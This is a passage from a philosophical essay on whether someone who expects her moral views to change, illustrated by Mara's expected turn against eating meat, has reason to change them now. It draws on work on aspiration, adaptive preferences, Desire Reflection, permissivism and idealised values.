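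On this account, Mara's friends could be teachers as well as a source of pressure. At first she might copy them, ordering what they order. Later she would understand what they are trying to avoid, and could decide for herself about a dish none of them had discussed. Someone under social pressure also begins by copying, so learning and giving in to pressure are hard to tell apart in the first few months. The difference becomes clearer once the learner can correct her teachers.

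According to Annas, new values develop out of motives learners already have. She describes virtues as "educated developments of our unformed motivations". Mara's dislike of seeing animals hurt would be such a motivation, and education would make it more discerning and reliable. This is close to what Ammann calls value refinement. Mara's concern for animals would become more definite, but she could still recognise it as her own.

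The comparison is weakest where a learner needs to check her progress. An apprentice can see whether the wall stays up, but Mara has no similar way to find out whether her moral sense is improving. A child who grows up in a strict sect can learn to spot immodest clothing at a glance. She will feel that she is seeing something in the clothes, and she will judge faster and more consistently than an outsider, but that doesn't show that anything is wrong with bare arms. In *Virtue as a Skill*, Annas discusses a stricter standard from Plato's early dialogues, which requires an expert to identify and justify the principles behind her practice. The sect's members would fail this standard if they can't justify their rules to anyone outside the sect. But it may be too strict, since plenty of kind people, like plenty of good cooks, can't explain what they do.

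Mara can check at least part of what she learns to notice. A pig farmer and an animal campaigner could agree on whether a sow is lame or distressed. If trained observers find distress only where the campaigners expect it, she should suspect the training.

### Understanding why something is wrong

Hills asks whether you could settle a question like Mara's, whether it is permissible to eat meat, by taking a friend's word. Many people feel that you should make up your own mind about whether it is wrong to eat animals, though few would object if you trusted the friend about whether animals can suffer. Paulina Sliwa discusses Eleanor, who has always enjoyed meat and has recently realised that it raises moral issues, but doesn't think them through for herself. Something seems to be missing even if Eleanor ends up with the right answer.

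Hills thinks that moral understanding is missing. This means grasping why a moral claim is true, and she describes it as a set of six abilities. Suppose that eating factory-farmed bacon is wrong because a pig suffers greatly for the sake of a small pleasure. Someone who understands this can follow another person's explanation of it and explain it in her own words. She can conclude from the suffering and the small pleasure that eating the bacon is wrong, and if she is told only that it is wrong, she can work out why. She can also reason in both of these ways about similar cases, such as foie gras. Acquiring these abilities takes practice, even though a friend could tell her in a sentence that eating the bacon is wrong.

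According to Hills, the abilities matter partly because they help a person judge new cases correctly, and partly because they affect how much credit she deserves. A shopkeeper who gives the right change only because someone told her to does the right thing, but not for the reasons that make it right.

Mara's forecast is a little like Eleanor's reliance on someone else, because it gives her a conclusion without the understanding behind it. That isn't a reason to ignore it. The blog post *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013) distinguishes settling for someone else's moral answer from using it while you continue to think. Reliable testimony doesn't reduce anyone's understanding, and it may protect a person from being talked out of a view she had good reason to hold. Hills herself allows that some people should defer to others, and Jones thinks Peter should accept that a man is sexist when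 the women tell him so. Peter has good evidence that the women recognise sexism better than he does, because they see cases that he only later comes to see. Mara would need similar evidence about her later self, such as finding that people who have learned about pigs are better at predicting which animals will fall ill.

None of Hills's six abilities requires a new value. Mara could acquire all of them and still care about exactly what she cares about now, with a clearer idea of what it commits her to. Some other philosophers expect understanding to involve more. In *Moral understanding*, Belkoniene (2024) argues that moral grasp is a kind of knowledge based on moral appreciation, which he connects with virtue. If he is right, Mara may not fully understand why it is wrong to hurt pigs until it matters to her that they are hurt. In *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, Sliwa objects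 that Hills can't account for the importance of first-hand experience. This also seems to be a problem for the idea that someone could acquire moral understanding by practising explanations without that experience.

If moral understanding were literally a way of seeing, it would be easier to explain why experience matters. Hills (2024), in *Is moral understanding a kind of moral vision?*, finds this idea promising but concludes that it faces a difficult dilemma. Mara therefore can't assume that learning to notice suffering would also teach her why it matters, or the reverse.

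### Working towards a value

Callard was a vegetarian when she visited relatives in Hungary, where every dish they cooked for her contained meat. She came to think that refusing it made her a bad guest, so she began to eat meat. She also tried to like it, because she thought a good guest should enjoy the food. Callard calls this *self-cultivation*. She changed her habits and tastes for the sake of hospitality, which she had valued all along.

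Callard contrasts this with her decision in her early twenties to pursue a doctorate in classics. She could see something good in a classicist's life, but if asked what she hoped to get out of it, she would have said something vague about fulfilment. She translated thousands of pages of Greek and Latin and went to Rome to speak Latin aloud. Gradually she came to feel grateful to the scribes who had copied the texts, and then responsible for passing them on. She calls this *aspiration*, which means working towards a value you can't yet fully appreciate.

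Mara would be cultivating herself if she learned to cook lentils because she already thinks animals matter. She would be aspiring if she only suspected that they matter more than she can currently feel, and spent her Saturdays at an animal sanctuary hoping to find out. On Callard's account, a person who values something believes that it is good, responds to it emotionally, sees it as giving her reasons to act, and thinks that these reactions are appropriate. Mara might already believe that animals matter but lack the other three.

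For Callard, an aspirant's values do change. In *Proleptic Reasons*, she argues that learning to value something new can't consist in satisfying the values one already has, so it requires a special, provisional kind of reason. But she also thinks that an aspirant comes to see more clearly. In *Self-Creation and Responsibility*, she describes aspiration as moving from an inadequate to an adequate grasp of a value, and points out that nobody can learn to grasp a value that isn't there. A would-be gangster can be ambitious but can't aspire, because being a gangster has no value for him to grasp.

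This limits how useful the idea is to Mara. If she calls the change she expects "aspiration", she is already assuming that her later view will be right about animals. A brother who thinks her friends have simply made her sentimental would reject that description, so she couldn't use it to answer him.

In his review of Agnes Callard's *Aspiration*, Katsafanas (2019) doubts that we need a special kind of reason to explain such changes. He used to detest running, although he liked being outdoors and having time to clear his mind. As he ran more, it became easier, and he began to appreciate other things about it, such as his control over his fatigue. He had ordinary reasons to run at each stage, and the balance of reasons shifted as his abilities grew. This explains well how Mara could sensibly begin with cooking and end up somewhere she hadn't planned. But Katsafanas came to love running for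 its own sake, so his values changed even if every step was reasonable.

It is also hard to tell whether you are learning to appreciate something or pretending to. *Review of Agnes Callard's "Aspiration"* (Thomason, 2019) gives the example of someone who is trying to like yoga and can't tell whether she feels relaxed or is only telling herself that she does. People face pressure to aspire to some things and not others, such as wanting kale instead of doughnuts. Mara's friends would probably admire her for crying at a film about pigs, so her tears may be poor evidence of what she has learned to see.

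### Sour grapes

In the examples so far, the later Mara has abilities that the present one lacks. Lacking an ability can also distort a person's present view. In La Fontaine's version of an old fable, a starving fox sees ripe grapes high on a trellis, can't reach them, and declares that they are too green. Jon Elster uses the fable in *Sour grapes* (2016), a chapter of a book first published in 1983, to introduce *adaptive preferences*, which people form by adjusting what they want to what they think they can get.

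Elster is concerned with utilitarians who judge a society by how well it satisfies people's wants. If someone keeps the fox away from the grapes, the fox has no complaint, because he thinks they are sour. But he thinks so only because he can't have them, so his lack of complaint hardly justifies keeping them from him.

Mara can't cook a decent meal without meat and dreads an argument at dinner, so giving up meat seems out of reach, and she may play down the case for it as the fox played down the grapes. If so, learning to cook without meat will remove a distortion in her judgment, and when she comes to think that eating meat is wrong, she will not be abandoning a view she formed by looking at the question fairly.

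Not every adjustment of this kind is a mistake. A woman of 40 who gives up wanting to be a ballet dancer and takes up painting has adapted to her circumstances, probably wisely, and she can still admit that ballet is wonderful. Elster's chapter begins with the economist Serge-Christophe Kolm's remark that the fox's attitude would be good Buddhism if he had not reached it through an illusion about the grapes. Mara has reason to worry only if she has had to misjudge pigs, or how much their suffering matters, to feel comfortable.

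The same process could distort her later view. After five years without meat, she may have lost her taste for it and be surrounded by people who don't eat it. She could then condemn meat-eating without giving up anything she wants, and she might enjoy thinking that other people are doing wrong. Similarly, a man whose doctor forbids him meat could soon come to object to it on moral grounds. Mara should therefore ask what she would lose by giving up each view.

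### Barriers to giving up meat

In *Similarities and Differences between Vegetarians and Vegans in Motives*, Dhont and Ioannidou (2024) surveyed 182 vegetarians and 335 vegans recruited through social media. They asked whether vegan meals are complicated or time-consuming to prepare, whether vegan food is hard to find away from home, and whether a vegan diet costs too much. On a scale from 1 to 7, where higher scores meant greater practical barriers, vegetarians averaged 3.83, which was 1.28 points higher than vegans. The gap in moral concern for animals was smaller, with vegetarians scoring 0.77 points lower than vegans. Vegetarians also reported less social support for a plant-based diet, averaging 4.07 compared with 4.87 for vegans.

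For both vegetarians and vegans, animal rights were the most important motive for avoiding meat and for avoiding dairy and eggs. But vegetarians considered animal rights a less important reason to avoid dairy and eggs than to avoid meat, while vegans considered them about equally important for both.

The barrier scores could mean that many vegetarians share the vegans' values and lack only their knowledge of vegan cooking, but they also fit other explanations. Vegans may find vegan cooking easy because they have been doing it for years. And a vegetarian who doesn't want to give up cheese has a motive to say that vegan food is expensive and hard to find. Dhont and Ioannidou surveyed everyone only once, so they couldn't tell whether low barriers had helped people become vegan or had resulted from being vegan. They make the same point about motives, since a person may become vegan because she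 cares about dairy cows, or come to care about them afterwards.

Dhont and Ioannidou's statistical analysis doesn't settle the matter either. After controlling for moral concern and several other factors, they found that people who saw more barriers were no less motivated by animal rights, and they suggest that barriers and motives may operate fairly independently. But if people respond to a difficult diet by caring less about animals, the effect would appear in their moral concern, which the analysis held constant. People who saw more barriers did report somewhat less concern for animals (a correlation of −0.24).

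Earlier studies that Dhont and Ioannidou cite give a more direct hint of sour grapes, because vegetarians were more likely than vegans to deny that animals suffer in the dairy and egg industries. Several researchers have argued that these industries cause considerably more suffering than meat production. Perhaps vegetarians play down the suffering behind the foods they haven't given up. Or they may not know about it, since milking a cow doesn't require killing her.

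Evidence about people who lapse is thinner. Dhont and Ioannidou excluded about 13% of self-described vegetarians (27 people) because they had eaten meat or fish in the previous three months, and about 19% of self-described vegans (79 people) because they had eaten some animal product. Some of these people had presumably lapsed, but others may have changed their diet less than three months earlier. Dhont and Ioannidou also cite other research in which many people who gave up a vegetarian or vegan diet altogether blamed cost, inconvenience or a lack of social support. We can't tell from these explanations whether their values changed. A woman who went back to chicken because she was too tired to cook may care about animals as much as ever, and someone who stopped caring may blame cost because that is less embarrassing to admit.

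All this concerns people who had already given up meat or tried to, but Hopwood, Stahlmann and colleagues (2024), in *Personality, self-knowledge, and meat reduction intentions*, studied people who still ate it. In the first of three studies, they asked 1,013 American meat-eaters how much meat they ate, and told some of them how this compared with the national average or official recommendations. Across the three studies, brief interventions like this had no meaningful effect on whether people intended to eat less meat. People who saw eating less meat as a moral matter were slightly more likely to intend it. So a lack of information about their own diet doesn't seem to be what keeps most meat-eaters from intending to eat less. But the researchers didn't teach anyone to cook. If they had given cooking lessons to a random half of the participants, and asked everyone for their moral views before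 and a year after, they could have seen whether the skill alone changes what people think is wrong.

### Imagining that the skill were free

Mara can try a simpler version of that experiment in her head. Suppose she wakes up tomorrow able to make forty vegetarian dinners as quickly and cheaply as she now fries a pork chop, while her beliefs about pigs and how much she cares about them stay the same. She should ask whether she would act differently and, separately, whether her moral judgment would change.

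If she expects to stop buying meat once she can cook, but her opinion of it would stay the same, then her concern for animals is already strong enough to change what she eats, and she lacks only the skill. It makes sense for her to learn to cook, but she doesn't need to revise her values.

If learning to cook would also make her take a pig's suffering more seriously, the difficulty of making dinner is probably influencing her opinion now, because how well she cooks has no effect on how much the pig suffers or whether its suffering matters. She should trust her current opinion less now. She should still learn to cook, because removing the temptation to discount the suffering is easier than correcting for it.

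What a person ought to do can sometimes depend on how hard it would be on them. Someone who would become seriously ill without meat may be right to think that he is allowed to eat it, and right to change his mind if a cure is found. Mara should therefore consider separately how bad meat-eating is for pigs and how much she can be expected to give up for them. How hard it would be for her to give up meat may affect the second answer, but not the first.

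If she would still act and judge the same way, cooking isn't the missing skill. She can then test self-command the same way, by imagining that her brother's irritation didn't bother her. If that makes no difference either, the change she foresees would have to come from something else, such as new information, her friends' influence or a new value.

The exercise doesn't work well for moral perception. If Mara could imagine in detail what she would notice after a month among pigs, she would already be able to notice most of it. She has to learn a little before she can judge, preferably from someone who knows pigs well and has no stake in whether she eats them. She may also be wrong that her cooking is what stops her, because people don't always know what is stopping them. She could test this by eating ready-made vegetarian meals for two weeks, which would require almost no cooking skill, and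 seeing whether she still wanted the pork chop.

### Values that a person never pays for

A sceptic could object that the free-skill test makes people look better than they are, since almost anyone would be good if it required no sacrifice. If Mara would protect pigs only when it required no money, effort or awkward conversation, perhaps she doesn't value them at all and merely likes to think that she does. Callard's account of valuing gives this objection some support. Callard believes that opera is valuable, but it doesn't matter much to her, and people who know her would be mystified if she travelled to Germany to hear one. Her mother, who values opera, might spend a lot of money to go. Mara may believe that animals matter in the way Callard believes that opera does, without valuing them herself.

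But the objection goes too far if it means that people hold only the values they currently act on, because nobody could then fail to live up to their values, or overcome that weakness later. Many of the students who condemned factory-farmed meat after the ethics classes still bought some, but it would be odd to conclude from this alone that none of them meant it. A person can also value something enough to make one sacrifice for it but not another. For example, vegetarians who have given up bacon for the sake of animals but still eat cheese may still care about cows.

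It is more useful to ask whether Mara makes any sacrifice or feels real regret. She might buy the more expensive eggs, or regret eating the chicken at her brother's house rather than just vaguely sense that regret would be appropriate. Aristotle distinguished the person who does wrong and regrets it from the person who does wrong without inner conflict, and only the first is a plausible example of someone who already holds the values but lacks the ability to act on them.

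Learning the skill is an even better test. If Mara values animals and only the cooking has stopped her, she should eat much less meat once she can cook. If she instead finds new reasons to wait, first that the shops are too far away and then that winter is a bad time to start, the sceptic was probably right about her.

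## Reasonable later views that give no reason to change now

Suppose Mara expects her view to change, and has ruled out social pressure, mistakes and missing skills as the cause. Even if only good reasons are left to explain the change, she may have no reason to change her view today. Several philosophers describe people who will reasonably want something later but would be wrong to want it now. Whether Mara is like them depends mostly on whether she expects to want something new or to believe something new.

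### Desire Reflection

The philosopher Frank Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, argues that if someone can tell in advance that she will regret a choice, she isn't being fully rational in making it. He turns this into a rule called *Desire Reflection*, which is the counterpart for desires of the Reflection principle for credences. It requires the strength of a person's present desire for something to equal the average strength of the desires she might have for it later, each weighted by how probable she thinks it is:

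D₁(A) = Σ d × P₁(D₂(A) = d)

D₁ is how much she wants A now, D₂ is how much she will want it later, P₁ is her present credence, and d ranges over the strengths her later desire might have.

Suppose a man would rate a week at the seaside 10 if it is sunny and 2 if it rains, and he thinks the two are equally likely. He should rate it 6 today. On Friday he will see a forecast he trusts completely, which will move his rating to 10 or 2, but the average of those is still 6.

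The rule allows people to foresee changes of taste. A woman can enjoy tea today and know that she will enjoy coffee more tomorrow. She breaks the rule only if she now wants tea for tomorrow's breakfast while knowing that tomorrow she will want coffee for that same breakfast.

To show why the rule is plausible, Arntzenius imagines a friend who starts with your beliefs and values, then learns something he isn't allowed to tell you. He can still advise you what to do, and you should take his advice. A later self who differs from you only in having more information is just like this friend, so her expected wishes should guide you too. In the rest of his paper, Arntzenius needs the rule only for cases where nothing changes except what the person knows.

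The argument doesn't work if the friend's values change too. If he has taken up sailing since you last spoke and advises you to buy a boat, he may have learned that boats are cheap this year, or he may just like boats now. His liking boats gives you no reason to buy one.

Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Desire Reflection*, also thinks that a rule of this kind is plausible only when desires change in response to evidence. He argues that Arntzenius's version can fail even then. Suppose a lottery ticket costs $1 and gives a woman a 50% chance of winning $1,000. Because of an administrative error, she has a 1 in 10,000 chance of winning even without a ticket. Later she finds out whether she has won, but by then she has forgotten whether she bought a ticket. Whether she has won or lost, she will hope that she didn't buy one, because she would then be a dollar better off. She can foresee that she will hope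 this, but she should obviously still buy the ticket.

However, the winner's hope is odd, because she takes the win for granted and hopes that it cost her nothing. If she asked instead what would have happened without a ticket, she would be glad to have bought one, since she would almost certainly have lost. So the example does less damage than it first appears to the idea that we should avoid foreseeable regret. But it does show that a person who consults her future wishes needs to know what she will be comparing.

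### The young mother and the deaf child

Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, examines an everyday way of making decisions. One evening, while deciding whether to work on a paper or go to a film, she realised that if she worked, she would be glad of it the next day, and concluded that she should work. Being glad, in her sense, means preferring what happened to what would have happened otherwise, whether or not one feels happy.

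Harman suggests that people who reason like this may be relying on a principle she calls *Reflection for Desires*. According to this principle, a person should already prefer something to be true if she reasonably believes that she will later have a reasonable preference for it, and that she won't then be in a worse position to know the facts or to judge what is valuable. These conditions exclude someone who is about to take a drug that will make her delighted with terrible choices, and an explorer who will come to believe, on misleading evidence, that his expedition was worth the expense.

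Harman thinks the principle is false, and her clearest counterexample is a fourteen-year-old girl who has decided to have a child. Having one so young will make it much harder to get a good education, and she may have a less fulfilling career. But she can predict that she will love the child and be glad that he exists. This later preference will be reasonable, and she needn't be misinformed to have it. Reflection for Desires therefore implies that she should prefer to conceive now, but Harman thinks she should wait until she is older.

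In the other main case, a couple have a deaf baby, Stevie, and must decide whether he should have a cochlear implant, a device that stimulates the auditory nerve. If they decide against it, he will probably grow up to be a happy deaf man, with friends, interests and strengths he owes partly to his deafness. His parents will love him as he is and won't wish he had become someone very different. Harman considers this attitude reasonable too, but argues that they should have chosen the implant. In her view, deafness limits a person's life in important ways, and what deaf culture offers doesn't make up for this.

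She acknowledges that this judgement is controversial. In *Transforming Others* (2015), Dana Howard rejects it, arguing that closing off some possibilities and opening others doesn't make a life worse overall. Howard also points out that many deaf people object to calling the implant a cure, because they don't think deafness needs one and because the implant only approximates hearing.

Harman's argument against the principle doesn't depend on her being right in this dispute. The principle implies that parents who have decided against the implant ought to prefer that decision, so it fails if they are merely free to prefer the other one. She needs the stronger claim, that deafness is considerably worse, to show that people can reasonably prefer an outcome that is worse in every way they should care about. The young mother's case can't show this because the actual outcome is better for her son,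 who would not exist if she had waited.

### Attachments that do not exist yet

Harman attributes the young mother's later view to attachment. She now loves a particular boy, which makes it reasonable for her to prefer a world with him in it, even though she may have no more information than she had at fourteen and be no better at judging what is good for people. At fourteen she had good reasons to wait, and she didn't yet love him, so this reason against waiting didn't yet apply. Her case also differs from that of someone who aspires to a value she can't yet appreciate, since a girl of fourteen may know very well how mothers feel about their children.

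Harman argues that beliefs differ from preferences because beliefs always aim at the truth. If a claim's truth doesn't change, a person who will have better evidence about it later has some reason to treat her later self as an authority. Her preferences needn't have one unchanging aim. Which preferences are reasonable for her can depend on whom she loves and what sort of person she has become.

Harman's army example extends the explanation to people who become attached to their own new character. A man considering joining the reserves in peacetime likes to challenge authority and doesn't mind being a bit lazy. He knows that service would make him tougher, more self-assured and more respectful of authority, and that he would come to value these traits, so he might conclude that he should enlist. Harman admits that this may look like good reasoning, but she thinks he would be making the same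 mistake, because he doesn't yet have the character that would make his later preference reasonable.

The army case is less convincing than the young mother's. Nothing is obviously wrong with enlisting, and a recruit might discover that self-assurance really is useful, and so learn something he could have taken into account earlier. The philosopher Philip Pettit raised a related worry with Harman, that she might have refuted the principle only for preferences that come from love. She replied that once we know the principle is false in general, we have no reason to believe a restricted version of it. Her reply seems hasty, because a later preference might have no authority if it comes from a new attachment but considerable authority if it comes from a better understanding of the options. Arntzenius's story about the friend supports the second claim.

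Richard Chappell, in the blog post *Rationality and Reflective Endorsement* (2008), doubts that the later preferences are strictly reasonable. He suggests that a parent who prefers the worse outcome is biased, but that we should be happy to have this bias because we are better off loving people as they are than always preferring whatever is best. Harman's answer to this kind of view is that such preferences are reasonable in themselves, not merely good for people to have. Whether the girl's later preference would be reasonable or only a welcome bias, it gives her no reason to conceive now.

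Wallace, in *Replies*, agrees that the young mother's decision was wrong even though she can't wholeheartedly regret it. He uses her case against the philosopher Bernard Williams's argument about the painter Gauguin, who in Williams's version wrongs his family by leaving them to paint in the South Seas. Williams argued that if Gauguin succeeded as an artist, he would be unable to regret leaving, and that this would justify his decision after the fact. Wallace accepts that Gauguin might be unable to regret leaving, but not that this would justify his decision.

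He also points out that this inability to regret can extend to terrible events, because people who love someone may be committed to affirming whatever that person's existence depended on. A woman whose grandparents met as war refugees, for example, may be unable to wish, all things considered, that the war had never happened, since without it neither she nor her children would exist. It would be absurd to conclude from this that the war was justified.

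### Glad either way

If the fourteen-year-old waits until her twenties, she will have a different child, love that child, and be glad that she waited. The argument from later gladness therefore supports both having a child now and waiting. Harman also rejects the conclusion that either choice is reasonable since the girl will be content whichever she makes. Her life will go so much better if she waits that having a child now would be unreasonable, however glad she would be.

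People also shouldn't simply choose whatever would make them most glad. Harman describes a mother of four who can barely support her family. A fifth child would leave her and the other four considerably worse off. If she has the child, she will find the thought of life without him unbearable, but if she doesn't, she will be only mildly pleased with her good sense. She would be much more glad of the worse choice, because loving a child stirs stronger feelings than having been prudent.

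Pettigrew goes further and argues that this sort of reasoning always relies on the wrong comparison. In one of his examples, a reader is choosing between a bleak novel and a frothy one, and at the moment she has no preference. Whichever she reads, she will get caught up in it and be glad she chose it. But the bleak novel will lower her spirits, and the frothy one will raise them. Suppose she would value having read each book as follows:

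| | Having read the bleak novel | Having read the frothy novel |
|---|---|---|
| After reading the bleak novel | 3 | 1 |
| After reading the frothy novel | 6 | 9 |

If she reads the bleak novel, she will be glad she did, because 3 is more than 1. But to decide between the novels, she should compare the 3 she would get from the bleak one with the 9 she would get from the frothy one, and she doesn't do that by asking whether she would be glad.

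In another example, Deborah has a virus that would give any child she conceives now a very high risk of aggressive cancer at around 40. If she waits three months, the risk will be gone. She would love either child, and Pettigrew supposes she would value her situation equally highly in both cases. But now, before either child exists, she strongly prefers to have the healthy one. Since her possible later selves don't favour either choice, she should follow her present preference and wait.

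Pettigrew and Harman disagree about ordinary cases like the paper and the film. Harman thinks later gladness is usually a sign that a choice is a good one, because people are usually glad when things have gone better. Pettigrew thinks reasoning from later gladness is bad unless the person adds further premises, for example about how much she would value the other choice if she made it. Howard, whose position is between theirs, thinks a person's later attitudes can help justify a choice, but only if she considers what they would be after each alternative. If she would be glad to have worked and would regret seeing the film, that counts in favour of working. If she is choosing between the paper and an evening with an old friend, she may well be glad either way, and would then have to decide on other grounds.

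Howard takes an example from the journalist A. J. Liebling, who described an old clown from the Fratellini family. The clown blessed his father for breaking his legs when he was a child, so that he would walk comically. His gladness hardly justifies what his father did. If the father had left his legs alone, the son would presumably have been glad of that too. Howard adds that a man with few other options may have persuaded himself to like the one he had. In Stevie's case, Howard thinks his parents could reasonably expect him to be glad whether or not he gets the implant, so they can't use his later gladness to decide.

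The same problem affects Mara if she expects to be glad that she gave up meat. Suppose 90 in 100 people like her would be glad they gave it up if eating meat is wrong, and 85 in 100 would be glad even if it isn't, because they would have new friends, new habits and a good opinion of themselves. Learning that she would be glad should then raise her credence that eating meat is wrong only from 0.2 to about 0.21. If only 45 in 100 would be glad when it isn't wrong, her credence should rise to about 0.33. To get some idea of which case is closer to the truth, she could ask people who considered giving up meat and decided against it how glad they are of their decision. If they are as glad as vegetarians are of theirs, she can learn very little from the vegetarians' gladness.

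Harman considers a similar difficulty in *Transformative experiences and reliance on moral testimony* (2015). Parents may tell other people that having children made their lives better when they know only that they are glad their children exist. She still concludes that it is generally reasonable to rely on what people say about the value of their own lives. Mara can likewise listen to vegetarians without treating their gladness as proof. She will learn more by asking them what is better about their lives, or what they now understand about animals, than by asking whether they would do it again.

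### Franklin's charities

The young mother and the recruit acquire new attachments, but Franklin expects only to change his priorities. He is the partner of Fernando, who expected to lose interest in charity. Franklin's pension scheme lets him choose whether 10% of his pension goes to health charities, educational charities, or no charity. He now prefers health to education, and either to no charity. He has seen relatives and friends come to prefer education as they aged, and he expects to do the same by the time he retires. Pettigrew supposes that Franklin considers both rankings rational and expects to move rationally from one to the other.

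If so, Franklin has no mistake to correct. When he retires, he won't think he was foolish to care most about health, and he doesn't now think he will be foolish to care most about education. Yet even the weakened Reflection principle, which applies only to rational changes, would require him to adopt the later ranking at once. Pettigrew considers this a reason to reject the principle.

He makes the same point with a case that doesn't involve values. Suppose an analyst's evidence justifies any credence between 0.44 and 0.47 that the stock market will crash next month. Over two hours she learns nothing new, but her credence drifts from 0.45 to 0.46. Both figures are reasonable, so even if she had foreseen the drift, she could reasonably have stayed at 0.45 until it happened. *Permissivism* is the view that a body of evidence can permit more than one rational response. Its opponents accept the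 *uniqueness thesis*, that any body of evidence permits exactly one.

Defenders of uniqueness would deny that Franklin can be rational both times unless he learns something in between. They would say he should correct his ranking of the charities now if it is wrong, and can ignore the later change if his ranking at retirement will be wrong. They can also argue that if his evidence supports both views equally well, his reason for holding one over the other must be something other than the evidence, such as his age. But it is hard to believe that the analyst's charts and figures require a credence of exactly 0.45, and that a colleague who says 0.46 is irrational.

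The uniqueness thesis also applies most naturally to beliefs. It would settle Franklin's case only if his ranking were a belief about which cause is objectively more valuable, and Pettigrew doubts that there is a fact about whether health or education is more valuable. A person could accept the thesis for beliefs about stock markets and still think that Franklin is free to care more about either cause.

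Even if permissivism is true, a rational later view can be evidence. Pettigrew borrows an example from the philosophers Michael Titelbaum and Matthew Kopec, in which ten people judge a series of claims. They all have the same evidence and reason equally well, but in different ways. On each claim, nine of them agree and are right, but nobody can predict who will be the odd one out. Suppose you judge that a claim is true. You should be 90% confident, because you are in the majority nine times out of ten. You then ask one of the others, chosen at random, and she judges that it is false. Your confidence should fall to 50%, because one of you must be the odd one out and it is equally likely to be either of you.

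Franklin's older relatives might be like the other people in the room. If they moved to education because they had seen which donations did lasting good, their change of mind is evidence about how to do good, and he should give it some weight now. If they simply came to care more about schools, their change gives him no such evidence. He can't tell which happened just from knowing that they are all sensible people who changed their minds.

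### What the later self would say about the earlier one

Mara can check whether her forecast is like these cases by asking what her later self would think of someone in her present position. The young mother can say that she is glad she had her son and also that she was too young. She would probably tell a fourteen-year-old daughter to wait. Her preference has changed, but her opinion of the decision may not have. The retired Franklin would say that his younger self's ranking was fine.

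The later Mara would say neither of these things. She would think it was wrong to eat bacon five years ago, and that it is wrong for her brother to eat it now. If there is a fact about whether eating bacon is wrong, her present and later views can't both be true, so her forecast is more like expecting to learn a fact than expecting to love a child. She can't use Harman's argument to dismiss the forecast.

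Harman considers an objection that would erase this difference. Once the girl is a mother, she will believe that it is reasonable to prefer having conceived, but she shouldn't believe this yet. If so, the case seems to refute the reflection rule for beliefs as well as the one for desires. Harman replies that she will believe only that the preference is reasonable for her at that time, and she can already believe that it will be. Mara can't reconcile her two views this way, because "eating meat is wrong" doesn't mean "eating meat is wrong for people who have come to care about pigs".

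Expressivists think that moral judgements express attitudes, so they would be less inclined to contrast learning a fact with acquiring a preference. But they can still distinguish Mara from the young mother, because the mother's preference is about her own son, while Mara's disapproval would apply to everyone who eats meat, including her present self.

We can use the question about the earlier self only to identify the kind of change, and a change of belief may still be for the worse. For example, the old clown might well recommend having their legs broken to other boys.

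Many real changes come partly from personal attachment and partly from reasons that others could share. A father who opposes same-sex marriage might change his mind after his son comes out. If he came to support his son's wedding but still opposed everyone else's, love would be enough to explain the change, and a man who expected to change in this way would have no reason to revise his general view beforehand. If he also came to support strangers' weddings, his general view would have changed. Love may have made him pay attention, but he could probably also give reasons that don't depend on loving anyone, such as what he had learned about the lives of gay couples. Another man could consider those reasons today, whether or not he had a gay son.

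Similarly, if Mara adopted a rescued pig, she would soon be horrified at the idea of anyone eating that pig. Her attachment would make her horror reasonable, but it gives her no reason to give up bacon now. However, she would also learn what pigs are like, and what she learned would apply to the pigs she eats. If she instead expects to move her donations from a children's hospital to an animal sanctuary, while still thinking both are good causes, she is in Franklin's position and can go on supporting the hospital until her priorities change.

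Permissivism might explain some of the change in Mara's view of meat too. Perhaps careful people with the same evidence can have a credence of 0.2 or 0.3 that eating it is wrong, and she will drift from one to the other. But she foresees reaching 0.9. To explain the whole change the way the analyst explains her own drift from 0.45 to 0.46, Mara would have to think that one person could reasonably be fairly sure that eating meat is acceptable while another with the same evidence could reasonably be almost sure that it is wrong. Few permissivists need to believe anything so strong. If Mara doesn't believe it either, and she expects to learn nothing new, she should look again for a mistake, a pressure or a missing skill.

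## Choosing the standard by which a future view counts as better

Mara needs a standard for comparing her two views before she can call one a mistake, but the obvious standards favour whichever self applies them. By her present values, the change would make her fussy about food and hard on her brother for the sake of animals that don't matter much, while by her later values it would end years of taking part in cruelty. Pettigrew raises the same difficulty about reflection, asking whether we should judge the improvement by the old values or the new ones when reflection changes values that were already rational.

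### Getting nearer the truth

A realist believes in moral facts that don't depend on what anyone thinks. For a realist, Mara's later view is better if it is closer to the truth, whether or not her earlier or later self approves of it.

This standard isn't circular, but she runs into a circle as soon as she tries to use it. A common way to measure how far a credence is from the truth is to square the gap between them, counting the truth as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Mara now has a credence of 0.2 that eating meat is wrong, and she expects to reach 0.9. Each self can calculate the average error she should expect from each credence:

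| Who is judging | Expected error of 0.2 | Expected error of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Mara now, with a credence of 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.65 |
| Mara in five years, with a credence of 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.09 |

Mara's present and later selves both want the truth, and each thinks she is much closer to it than the other. When credences are judged by their closeness to the truth, everyone expects her own to do better than any other fixed number. Mara can expect her later credence to be more accurate only if she treats it as evidence, as she would a weather forecast, and to do that she needs some reason to trust how she will reach it. So even a realist needs signs of good moral thinking that she can recognise before she knows the answer.

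Error theorists agree with realists that moral judgements are claims about moral facts, but they think there are no such facts. If they are right, Mara's later view might be more consistent than her present one, or easier to live with, but it couldn't be closer to a moral truth.

### What a better-informed Mara would think

*Idealising subjectivists* think that what is valuable for a person depends on her *idealised values*, which Lukas Gloor defines in *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated* as what she would value if she were "perfectly wise and informed". On this account, Mara's later view is better if it is closer to the view that this ideal Mara would hold. The view she actually holds in five years may differ from the ideal Mara's, since she probably won't be perfectly wise by then.

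An anti-realist can use this account to make sense of moral mistakes. Gloor sees his own past changes of mind as attempts to follow arguments that fitted intuitions he already held deeply, rather than as random shifts, and he expects more changes of the same kind.

However, the account makes the standard depend on the person. If full information would leave Mara's brother unmoved, his idealised values might permit eating bacon even though hers forbid it. A perfectly informed and consistent person who still enjoyed cruelty would not be mistaken about what was valuable relative to him. Many realists consider this a good reason to reject the account, but some of its defenders accept the implication.

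### Improvement by standards she already holds

Expressivists, who take moral judgements to express attitudes, can also call a view true. But as Gamester (2022) points out in *Fallibility without Facts*, they usually explain this by saying that "it is true that eating meat is wrong" is more or less another way of saying that eating meat is wrong. Someone who calls her own view true in this sense only repeats it, without explaining how it could be mistaken.

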